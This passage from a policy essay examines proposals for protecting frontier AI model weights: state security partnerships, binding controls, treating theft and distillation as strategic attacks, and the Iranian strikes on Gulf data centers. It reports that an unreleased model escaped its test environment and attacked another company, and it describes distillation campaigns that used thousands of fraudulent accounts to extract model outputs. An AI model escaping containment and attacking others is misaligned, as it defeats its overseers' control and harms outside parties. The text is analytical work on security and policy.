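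The government may also have less to teach the companies than the proposals assume. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. Intelligence agencies know far more than the companies about foreign spies but less about how a training run works, so they would need the companies' engineers to tell them which machines and files matter most.

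### Public research and secure facilities

Developers need security equipment that does not exist yet, and issuing warnings won't produce it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, wants the government to fund its development. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint toward SL5, with the National Security Council and the White House science office coordinating the agencies.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund tools to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers intended, and others to rewrite insecure code. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would pay for AI hardware that resists tampering. The government would also help manufacturers use protective technology that it has sometimes declined to share. The Commerce Department would trace the supply chain, including shipping routes, to find where someone could interfere with a component.

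Four times a year, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would. They would exploit secret software flaws, break into facilities, deceive employees and use real insiders' passwords. The results would help settle the disagreement among RAND's experts about the best defenses. The exercises could also deter foreign attacks directly. If foreign agencies learned that America's own hackers had repeatedly failed to get in, they might lower their estimate of success, even without knowing which defense had worked. However, each exercise would expose some of the methods the American agencies use to spy abroad, so they may hold back their best ones and make the test too easy.

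Nevo wants the government to have these tools ready without necessarily using them at once, which he calls "optionality". This addresses the complaint that strong security slows research, because a developer can carry on as before until its models become dangerous or valuable enough to justify the trouble. But the tools don't protect a model until they are in use. The SL5 Task Force allows six months to put its standard into effect, and a spy could copy the model during that time. A government that chose to wait would need to recognize the dangerous model well before a foreign agency did.

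Nevo would also have the sprint build data centers, starting with small prototypes that run trained models but do not train them from scratch. If these worked, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them, roughly as contractors operate the Energy Department's national laboratories.

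The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, proposed a more detailed version of the first step in August 2026. It wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centers such as RAND to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility at SL4 or SL5. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a version that could serve a large organization would cost $277–345 million. AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers could contribute the hardware. These sums are small for the industry, and even the larger version would cost less than 2% as much as Nevo's full program.

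The facility would normally host sensitive government work, but a developer could move its model weights there in an emergency. It could also hold new models during testing, since defenses against spies can also make it harder for a model to escape. IFP considers this useful after an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Moving a model's weights to a government building would protect them only from then on. A thief might already have copied them from the developer's own data center, where the model was trained, and the developer's employees would still know the research methods. If the company continued to sell the model, it would need copies elsewhere to serve its customers. A government building is therefore most useful for a powerful model that the developer has not yet released and does not intend to sell soon.

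Someone would have to declare the emergency. A company that decided for itself might delay, because the transfer would interrupt its research and reveal that its security was inadequate. If the government could order the transfer, the company would lose control of its most valuable property at short notice, and the arrangement would no longer be voluntary. Nevo leaves the government free to require, reward or permit the use of the new tools.

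Time is a more basic problem than money. A sprint that began in early 2027 would end in 2029 or 2030, after OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. The proof of concept could come sooner and would at least show which parts of the design fail. Public research also offers some protection against favoritism if the government makes the tools available to every developer. The secure building is harder to share, and if it has room for only one company's model, officials will have to choose which company uses it.

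### Binding minimum controls

Companies can decline advice and subsidized tools. In *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, propose a single set of mandatory minimum controls for frontier developers, covering how they store weights, run training and restrict insiders. They compare this to the regulation of nuclear security and of the core systems in financial markets.

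One proposal is for Congress to designate AI and its supply chain as a critical infrastructure sector. The aim is for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set and enforce security baselines and receive mandatory incident reports, and for AI companies to get priority for federal help. Congress would have to grant the enforcement powers in addition to the designation, because CISA's work with companies in the 16 sectors the United States already recognizes is largely voluntary.

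A common rule has a great advantage over voluntary help because it also binds a developer's American rivals. A regulator could require the $500 million security program that the company in the earlier example turned down. The company would lose less ground by complying because its domestic competitors would face the same expense and delays. Its Chinese competitors would not, but they would find it harder to steal the company's work.

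Companies in these partnerships would give up their freedom to decide how much risk to accept. They would also lose some privacy, because they would have to report their failures and might have government officials working on their premises. As some compensation, Heiding and Inglis would offer federal contracts, export privileges and reduced liability to companies that adopt certain controls, such as requiring several employees to approve access to the model weights.

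Companies that fear punishment tend to hide their failures. Heiding and Inglis point to Singapore and Australia, which separate the people who respond to cyberattacks from the people who enforce the law. Under their plan for the United States, however, CISA would both help companies after a breach and enforce the rules they might have broken. The AI Assistance Office they also propose could take the reports and handle the emergency work instead, which would keep the two roles separate.

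Their evidence shows the scale of the problem better than it supports this remedy. They cite a catalog of more than 300 serious cases of Chinese cyber espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. The catalog lists only successful thefts, so the defenses failed in every case. It does not show how many attempts failed, or whether companies under binding rules did better than others.

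A legal minimum also has to be achievable. With developers at roughly SL3, a rule that took effect soon could not demand much more than protection against criminals and insiders. It would still help by raising the weakest developer to the level of the others, which would leave foreign agencies fewer easy targets. To keep out the most capable states, the minimum would need to rise as the publicly funded research produced results.

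Regulators are slow, as the delays to the 2022 incident reporting law show, and AI security is changing quickly. A rule that named particular products could be out of date before it took effect. A rule that required a result, such as surviving a mock attack by the NSA, would stay relevant longer, but the NSA would need enough staff to carry out the attacks.

Small developers have a different complaint, because a guarded building or a vetting department costs them as much as it costs a large company. Heiding and Inglis limit their minimum controls to frontier developers, which spares most startups. However, a young company would face its largest security bill just as it caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Public money for newcomers could reduce this advantage for incumbents. Exempting firms because they are small would not be safe, since a dangerous model is equally useful to a thief whatever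 the size of its owner.

For now the main obstacle is political. The Trump administration has promised to cut the burden of cyber regulation. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that the partnerships in the June 2026 memorandum are voluntary.

### Developers as strategic national assets

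In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that frontier developers resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and evaluate safety, and the state would enforce secrecy around sensitive assets such as weights.

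Developers of high-risk models would need government-audited data centers. Their staff would need federal clearances and continuing security training. A new classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A task force of company executives, computer scientists and security officials would define the classification levels, based on criteria such as how well a model plans and acts on its own.

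The US Atomic Energy Act already does something similar for nuclear weapons by making information about their design secret, even if a private citizen works it out alone. But few people outside government have a use for a bomb design, while millions use AI models at work. A high-risk model may be built with much the same methods as an ordinary one, which would make it hard to classify the first without restricting the second.

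These partnerships would affect foreign employees first. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) note that the leading companies rely on people from many countries, and write that enough of these people must believe their work makes more than one country safer. If only citizens could get clearances, a developer might have to remove some of its best researchers from its most important projects, and they could take what they know to a competitor abroad.

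The damage to a company depends on how many of its jobs need a clearance. If the rule covered only people who can reach the weights, the company could keep most of its foreign researchers and let them work through restricted software. Arnold's rule would also cover the methods, which the researchers develop. It would protect more of what a spy wants, but the company would lose far more of its staff.

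Arnold describes the government's spending as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the leading developers. But Zelikow and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, doubt that public money could replace private investment, because developers need so much capital. A government that relies on these companies therefore has an interest in their profits. A developer can't easily sell a model that is a state secret. The stricter the classification, the more income the government would have to replace, and the more say it would expect in how the company is run.

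Public money would also make favoritism worse, since Arnold's plan would deliberately strengthen the leading companies. Zelikow and colleagues argue that developers with a special role and special support should not be able to use these to gain an unfair commercial advantage. In the past, the US government limited how far companies in this position could expand into neighboring businesses or combine with competitors. A similar rule might stop a protected AI developer from buying its rivals or dominating the market for the chips it uses.

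Zelikow and colleagues explain that the Defense Production Act allows the president to put defense needs first in line for chips, energy and software, and even to commandeer production from a company such as Nvidia. They advise against relying on coercion or nationalization, and recommend creating conditions in which the companies can prosper if they perform well. Arnold likewise thinks a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, may be unnecessary.

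Their partnership is mainly meant to get the companies to help the government assess what hostile states could do with AI. They raise protection for the companies near the end of their list of issues. They write that data centers are easy to find and attack, and that the companies that invest in them "will look to governments to actively defend them." They do not specify whether this means missile defenses, armed guards or military hackers.

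Later events have supported the prediction. ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* reports that Iranian attacks in the Gulf have hit a handful of data centers, which two writers at West Point's Modern War Institute take as a sign of a broader strategic shift. The case for state defense against missiles and drones is that a developer can thicken its walls and keep spare equipment, but it can't lawfully run an air defense battery or move the building.

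Active defense of every large data center would be expensive, so officials would have to rank them. They would base the ranking more on the machines at each site than on the company using them, because one developer may train its models at several sites shared with unrelated customers. Military hackers would need access to a company's private network to stop an intruder inside it, so the company would have to trust them with the files it was trying to protect.

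### What happens to the cyber division of labor

The proposals rearrange the work of denial and leave most of the rules on punishment as they are.

| Element | Voluntary help | Public research and facilities | Binding minimum controls | Strategic national assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner defense | Kept | Changed: the state develops tools and guards any weights it houses | Changed: the state sets the minimum and the owner carries it out | Dropped as the main rule for high-risk models and for defense against military attack |
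| Voluntary state help | Kept and expanded | Kept, unless the government makes adoption compulsory | Changed: advice is optional, but controls and incident reports are not | Dropped for high-risk models |
| State monopoly on retaliation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Response threshold set by effects | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tolerance of espionage | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Heiding and Inglis want to change the last two elements by having the government punish large-scale theft of AI as a strategic attack. Congress could adopt their minimum controls without this proposal.

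State ownership and secrecy might affect how a foreign government expects Washington to react. Bombing a government data center, especially one with soldiers inside, is more plainly an attack on the United States than bombing a private one. But a foreign government may expect a weaker reaction to theft if the model belongs to the state. China's 2015 promise covers only theft for commercial advantage. If the government classifies a model as a state secret or moves its weights into a federal building, a Chinese agency that copies it is stealing from a government, which is espionage of a kind both countries practice and expect.

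## Treating the theft of AI models as a strategic attack

Security partnerships make AI models harder to steal, but the likely punishment for stealing them remains mild. Heiding and Inglis, who proposed the binding security controls, also want to change the punishment, and call on the US government to declare in legislation and formal policy that large-scale theft of AI intellectual property is a strategic attack.

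Under this declaration, such a theft would trigger economic sanctions, tighter export controls and criminal prosecution. If necessary, the United States would add cyber countermeasures, including disruption of the adversary's infrastructure. The US government already uses sanctions and indictments against foreign hackers, but the declaration would commit it to using them. It would also let the government disrupt infrastructure in response to a theft that only copied files. Heiding and Inglis do not say how large a theft must be to count as "large-scale", or which thefts would justify which response.

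### The line between espionage and attack

Governments have long distinguished spying from attacking, and the proposal would move theft from the first category to the second. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to the law of cyber operations by an international group of lawyers, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself. A state may still break the law by how it spies, for instance if it damages the computers it enters.

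This limits the most aggressive response on the list. A government can generally impose sanctions, restrict exports or prosecute a thief without showing that another state broke international law, but it may not normally disable that state's infrastructure. The law makes an exception for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. If copying files does not break international law, the theft would not justify a countermeasure. The United States could argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether an intrusion that only copies data does so. One country could not settle the question by calling the theft a strategic attack.

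It is also hard for a company to tell theft from sabotage, because an intruder who can copy a model's weights may be able to corrupt them too, and the break-in looks the same either way. Governments currently tend to wait and see what the intruder does. A government that treated theft as an attack could respond sooner, but it would run a greater risk of retaliating against a spy who intended only to observe.

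### Why AI might be an exception

Heiding and Inglis argue mostly from history. Chinese hackers broke into the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel in 2004. Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009, and Huawei, a Chinese competitor, expanded into its markets. In 2011 China's Sinovel stole wind-turbine software from American Superconductor, then sold turbines containing it to the United States. Heiding and Inglis think America's weak responses encouraged more theft. Nortel is a doubtful example, because an accounting scandal and a slump in its industry also hurt the company.

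The better argument is that a thief who copies model weights could use them almost at once, given suitable chips and some competent engineers, whereas a thief who steals the plans of a jet engine still needs factories and years of practice to build one. The victim also cannot get the copy back, and by the time an ordinary criminal case reached trial, the thief might already have got most of the use out of the model.

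But a model that is useful immediately can also be out of date within a year. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in the online national security law journal Just Security. Stealing today's best model might therefore save a Chinese developer only about seven months.

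In some fields the lead may be even shorter. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites an American developer's assessment that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu publishes the weights, so anyone can download them. The case for an exception is therefore strongest for a model that can automate AI research, where even a few months' gain matters.

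### Four cases the declaration would have to sort

The declaration applies most easily to a foreign agency that breaks into a frontier developer's network and copies the weights of its best model. Even in this case, "large-scale" needs a definition. The model's capabilities are a better measure than the number of files, since a single set of weights could matter more than a million emails, and the weights of an obsolete model might matter very little. The declaration would also cover theft for military purposes, which China's 2015 promise did not cover.

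Linwei Ding was able to steal AI trade secrets from Google without breaking in because he worked there as a software engineer. The stolen material filled more than 2,000 pages and included details of Google's chips and infrastructure. While still employed at Google, he secretly became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

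Ding's theft was serious but is hard to classify as a strategic attack. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. Sanctioning China for Ding's conduct could therefore punish it for a theft it had not directed. Ordinary prosecution worked in his case because he was in the United States, but it would not have reached an accomplice in Beijing.

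Distillation through fraudulent accounts is further from an attack. Developers often distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission, without objection. A foreign company that uses false identities to distill a model deceives the model's owner and violates the terms of service, but it doesn't break into the owner's network. If violating the terms were enough to make distillation a strategic attack, a company could change what counts as an attack on the United States by editing those terms.

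A state might also spy only to judge how dangerous a rival's project is, by reading test results, counting chips or finding out when a training run will end. Such knowledge can reassure a government that would otherwise assume the worst, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on it. The declaration covers intellectual property theft, so it probably would not cover a stolen training schedule, but it might well cover a stolen model. An agency could copy a model just to assess it, because running its own tests is the most reliable way to learn what the model can do. The victim would see that the model had been copied but would have to guess why.

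A narrower declaration would avoid most of these problems. It could cover only the copying of a frontier model's weights, or of the main methods for building one, by a foreign state or on its orders. Ding's theft would remain a crime, distillation would have its own penalties, and spies could still count chips. The declaration would still cover an agency that copied the weights only to test them. That is probably unavoidable, because the agency could later use the copy for something else.

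### Washington's response to distillation

The government has gone furthest toward punishing AI theft in cases of distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' answers. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

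The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass as busy customers. Commercial middlemen ran them, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the distillation with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly aimed at learning how Claude writes software and uses tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gave it a signal for training its own model.

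The White House made its April accusation against entities "principally based in China" in NSTM-4, a memorandum dated April 23. It also promised to share information with American developers and help them improve their defenses, but on punishment it promised only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three Chinese developers and sent a formal message to Beijing. A follow-up memo, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, recommends specific accountability mechanisms and a policy that connects distillation with access to advanced chips.

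The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on April 15, has a more definite plan. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies that distill American models without permission, and the middlemen who sell them access. The department would then publish a list of the attackers. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List. American firms need a license to supply certain technology to the foreign organizations on that list. The president could also freeze the companies' property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them.

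The bill uses the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations. These penalties apply to people who break the sanctions, such as an American banker who knowingly moves money for a blocked company. The bill does not make distillation itself a crime. A sanctioned Chinese developer would lose its American property, customers and suppliers, so the severity of the punishment depends on how much property and business it has in the United States.

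As introduced, the bill also defines a "model extraction attack" by how someone queries the model. A hacker who copies the weights without querying the model seems to fall outside the definition, although the bill's opening statement mentions weights. Other laws cover the break-in, but the newest deterrent would apply to partial copying, not to theft of the whole model.

Breaking the owner's ban on training other models meets the definition, even without a false account. In Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a suggestion that Congress require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would spare a researcher who misreads the terms of service. It also reports a proposal to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, because the government might otherwise rely too heavily on what American developers tell it about their competitors.

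The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation because existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate against distillation on this scale. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $35 million through 2031.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version on April 22. In June the text went to the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently as an amendment to the annual defense bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled. If the House bill included the distillation text, the Senate would still have to agree to it. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was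 still urging Congress to pass the act. By early December there was no sign that it had become law.

The warnings do not appear to have stopped the practice. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot, one of the companies named in February, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The House committees' November report again recommends penalties. This is evidence that warnings without penalties do not work, but it does not show how the companies would react to heavy sanctions.

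### Fixed promises and room to bargain

Heiding and Inglis want theft to trigger a response automatically. Under the House bill, the president "may" impose sanctions but does not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a president who can delay or withhold sanctions has something to offer a Chinese developer that agrees to stop. The drawback is that the developer may expect the president to withhold them for some other reason, such as a trade deal.

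The earlier Just Security essay proposes a sequence of steps to keep both advantages. The government would first put the three developers on the Entity List. If they continued, it would sanction the people and middlemen involved and stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training. As a last resort, it would block the developers entirely. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it. An adversary would learn more from a published sequence than from the phrase "strategic attack", and would have a reason to stop partway. However, the adversary would also learn which early steps are mild enough to ignore.

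### Would punishment deter theft?

Attribution limits what any declaration can achieve. Suppose a developer notices half of all thefts of its weights, and the government can identify the thief confidently enough to act in 60 percent of those cases. If the government now retaliates in half of the cases where it could act, a thief faces a 15 percent chance of punishment. Even if a declaration led it to retaliate every time, that chance would rise only to 30 percent.

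In the earlier example of the $1 billion model, doubling the chance of punishment from 15 to 30 percent would reduce the share of attempts that the owner must stop from about 98 to 90 percent. This is an improvement, but the owner would still need good defenses.

Distillation is easier to attribute in one respect, because the developer sees every question the distiller asks. The House bill would let officials infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the questions, coordination between accounts, and the timing of a competitor's new model. But it would be easier to show from this evidence which company benefited than whether the Chinese government was involved. Sanctions on a company don't require proof of government involvement. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it acts against American security or foreign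 policy interests. Disabling a country's infrastructure would require much better evidence.

The United States also spies on foreign technology companies. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. American officials reply that they don't steal secrets to enrich American companies. The declaration would weaken this defense because it treats AI theft as an attack whatever the thief's purpose. China could issue the same declaration and apply it to an American agency that copied a Chinese model to learn its capabilities.

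For now the United States would probably gain more than China from a mutual ban, since American developers have more to steal and many Chinese developers publish their weights anyway. That could change if Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, because American intelligence would then have more reason to steal them. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes reports that Beijing has considered such restrictions.

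Another charge of hypocrisy is that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without the owners' permission. Just Security answers that copyright owners can sue those developers in American courts, and that American security is at stake whether or not the developers behaved well. This argument justifies responding to distillation, but it may not persuade the foreign governments whose help the United States needs against middlemen abroad.

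Past leniency makes the threat less believable. Some of the more than 300 Chinese thefts in the catalog that Heiding and Inglis cite were punished. In 2018 an American court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, and the company agreed to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million. But the fine and settlement came seven years after the theft, and American Superconductor had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A foreign agency could reasonably conclude that punishment for theft would come late and that it could afford the penalty.

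The best evidence that threats can work is still China's 2015 promise, made under the threat of sanctions. The evidence on the Entity List is less encouraging. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but Zhipu later built the open-weight model that a US government assessment rated the best at hacking. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions. A rule extending the restrictions to subsidiaries would help, but the Trump administration suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, wants penalties that make distillation "cost more than they yield," and the penalties so far probably fall well short of that.

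Punishment can't undo a theft, but it can deter one if the thief expects it, and it can make the stolen model less valuable. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, so export controls can limit how widely a thief uses it. A ban on products built with the model can keep the thief from selling them in wealthy countries. Neither measure would stop an intelligence agency from using a single copy for hacking.

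Late punishment works better against distillation than against the theft of weights. A distiller needs access to each new American model, so sanctions imposed after one campaign can still affect whether it begins another. But an agency that steals the weights of a model capable of automating AI research may never need to steal another model.

### The five elements after a theft declaration

The declaration would leave companies in charge of their own defense, and only the government could retaliate. It would mainly change the rules about which acts deserve retaliation. The House bill changes those rules only for distillation.

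| Element | Strategic-attack declaration | House distillation bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owner defense | Kept | Kept |
| Voluntary state help | Kept | Kept: developers choose whether to share information |
| State monopoly on retaliation | Kept | Kept |
| Response threshold set by effects | Changed: a large theft is enough, even if it destroys nothing | Changed for distillation: unauthorized extraction is enough, whatever the damage |
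| Tolerance of espionage | Dropped for large-scale AI theft | Dropped for distillation, kept for other spying |

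## Treating attacks on AI companies as attacks on the nation

Even if a foreign state can't steal an AI company's models, it may be able to destroy the machines that run them. Emily Harding, a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), wants the US government to deter such attacks by publicly promising to view an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She proposed this policy in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, which CSIS published on March 19, 2026.

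The government would not have to say which companies it meant. Harding thinks this vagueness would extend protection widely without limiting the government's options. She wants the government to respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force" to send a clear message.

Harding adds that the government should give the companies priority access to intelligence, because they complain that what they get now is thin, inconsistent or late. It should also check whether their insurance pays out after acts of war and, if not, consider acting as a backup insurer.

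The proposal covers technology companies in general, including several that frontier AI developers depend on. Anthropic's Claude, for example, runs partly on Amazon's machines. Harding argues that armed forces increasingly need such companies, as Ukraine did when Microsoft's engineers helped it resist Russian cyberattacks. She warns that without government protection the companies may become less willing to support the military.

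### The Gulf data center strikes

Harding was responding to the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a third in Bahrain was damaged. No country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime before, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

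Amazon divides each region of its cloud service into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes defeated this design by impairing two of the UAE's three zones at once. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports outages at three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem. Many of the exposed businesses had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and had not known their computing passed through it.

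Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. Amazon said a drone had struck close to the site. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed Iran had targeted the site deliberately. The difference could matter a great deal under Harding's policy, because a drone that narrowly missed Amazon's building was an attack on Amazon, not an accident like debris from a strike on something else.

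On March 11 a news outlet linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran planned to strike. The sites belonged to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The same day a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center in Tehran used by Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. The center held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army, and the strike disrupted their pay.

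The IRGC issued a broader threat on March 31, naming 18 American companies. It accused them of helping to choose and track people for assassination, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). On April 1 a drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain. The IRGC claimed to have destroyed the site and called the attack a "first practical warning", in a statement carried by The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain*. The IRGC also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, which two Naval War College researchers writing for the Modern War Institute describe as damaged.

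Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi. Iran said it would strike the campus if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21 the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Aaj TV could not verify the claim (*Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, the IRGC was retaliating for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. The article reported that Amazon's services were unaffected because the company had moved its customers elsewhere long before.

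On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, adds that most customers had relocated by then, using backups where they had them.

Iran gave several reasons for these attacks. State television said the IRGC had struck in March to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. By April Iran was citing assassinations, and in July it cited Darkhovin. RUSI's researchers think Iran probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used the sites. They suggest it may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt any military computing there, or make ordinary people feel the war.

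The Georgia Tech researcher offers a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit data centers because they are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. If this explanation is right, a promise to protect only data centers might shift attacks to other targets, such as hotels.

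### What Washington did about the losses

The White House responded to the March 31 threat the same day. According to Asianet Newsable, an official said the American military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran" and pointed to a 90 percent fall in missile and drone attacks. The reported strike on Amazon in Bahrain came the next day.

The US government does not appear to have announced a military response specifically to Amazon's losses. American forces were already bombing Iran, so an extra raid on Amazon's behalf would have been hard to distinguish from the rest of the campaign. Because the two countries were already at war, a threat to treat Iran as an attacker could add little deterrence, so the war provides little evidence about whether Harding's policy would work in peacetime.

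No government appeared to have adopted a policy like Harding's by early December 2026. RUSI notes that regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States already treat data centers as critical or essential infrastructure. That status does not commit those governments to respond to an attack with force.

### When a strike on a company justifies self-defense

The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense if it suffers an "armed attack". A missile strike on a developer's data center in Virginia would clearly qualify. A strike on the same company's building in Dubai is primarily an attack on the UAE, which may defend itself and ask the United States to help. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that the victim state must request help before other states can fight on its behalf.

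It is less clear whether American ownership of the building would allow the United States to act without a request. The closest ruling concerns ships. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a mine damaged the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* and a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker that had switched to the American flag to get the US Navy's protection. The United States then destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf and said it had acted in self-defense.

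The court rejected that argument in 2003. It found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or that anyone had aimed it at that particular ship. It also ruled that because the *Texaco Caribbean* did not fly the American flag, an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship. A data center in Dubai has no flag, so American ownership is a weak legal basis for going to war over an attack on it.

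The US government takes a broader view of its rights. It has long claimed that it may defend its citizens abroad, and the Pentagon's standing rules of engagement allow US forces to defend American commercial assets in some circumstances. A declaration like Harding's would therefore build on an existing American position, but it could not make other countries accept that position.

Force used in self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it should stop the attack or prevent the next one. Most governments consider armed retaliation unlawful if its only purpose is to punish. Destroying the base that launched the drones could meet the standard for self-defense, but bombing an unrelated target to send a message would not, so the government would need a better justification than that for "decisive force".

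### When a data center becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, a separate body of law, governs what each side may attack once fighting has started. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a country can start a war illegally and still bomb a particular data center lawfully. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the law scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain how these rules apply in the Gulf.

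A data center is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. A building that stores military intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets would normally qualify, but one that holds personnel files for park rangers would not. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make all its buildings targets, because a building must itself be doing military work or going to do it. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian.

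There is no public evidence that the Gulf data centers were doing such work. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military bases. But armed forces also like to run AI close to the fighting to save time, so it remains possible. If Iran really attacked the sites to find out what they did, it did not meet the legal requirement to establish that before attacking.

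Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Under the prevailing legal view, military use makes the whole building a target, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to the civilian servers inside against the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must, while the United States and Israel hold that this is unnecessary, at least when nobody could hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The American position therefore makes it easier to lawfully bomb an American company's data center.

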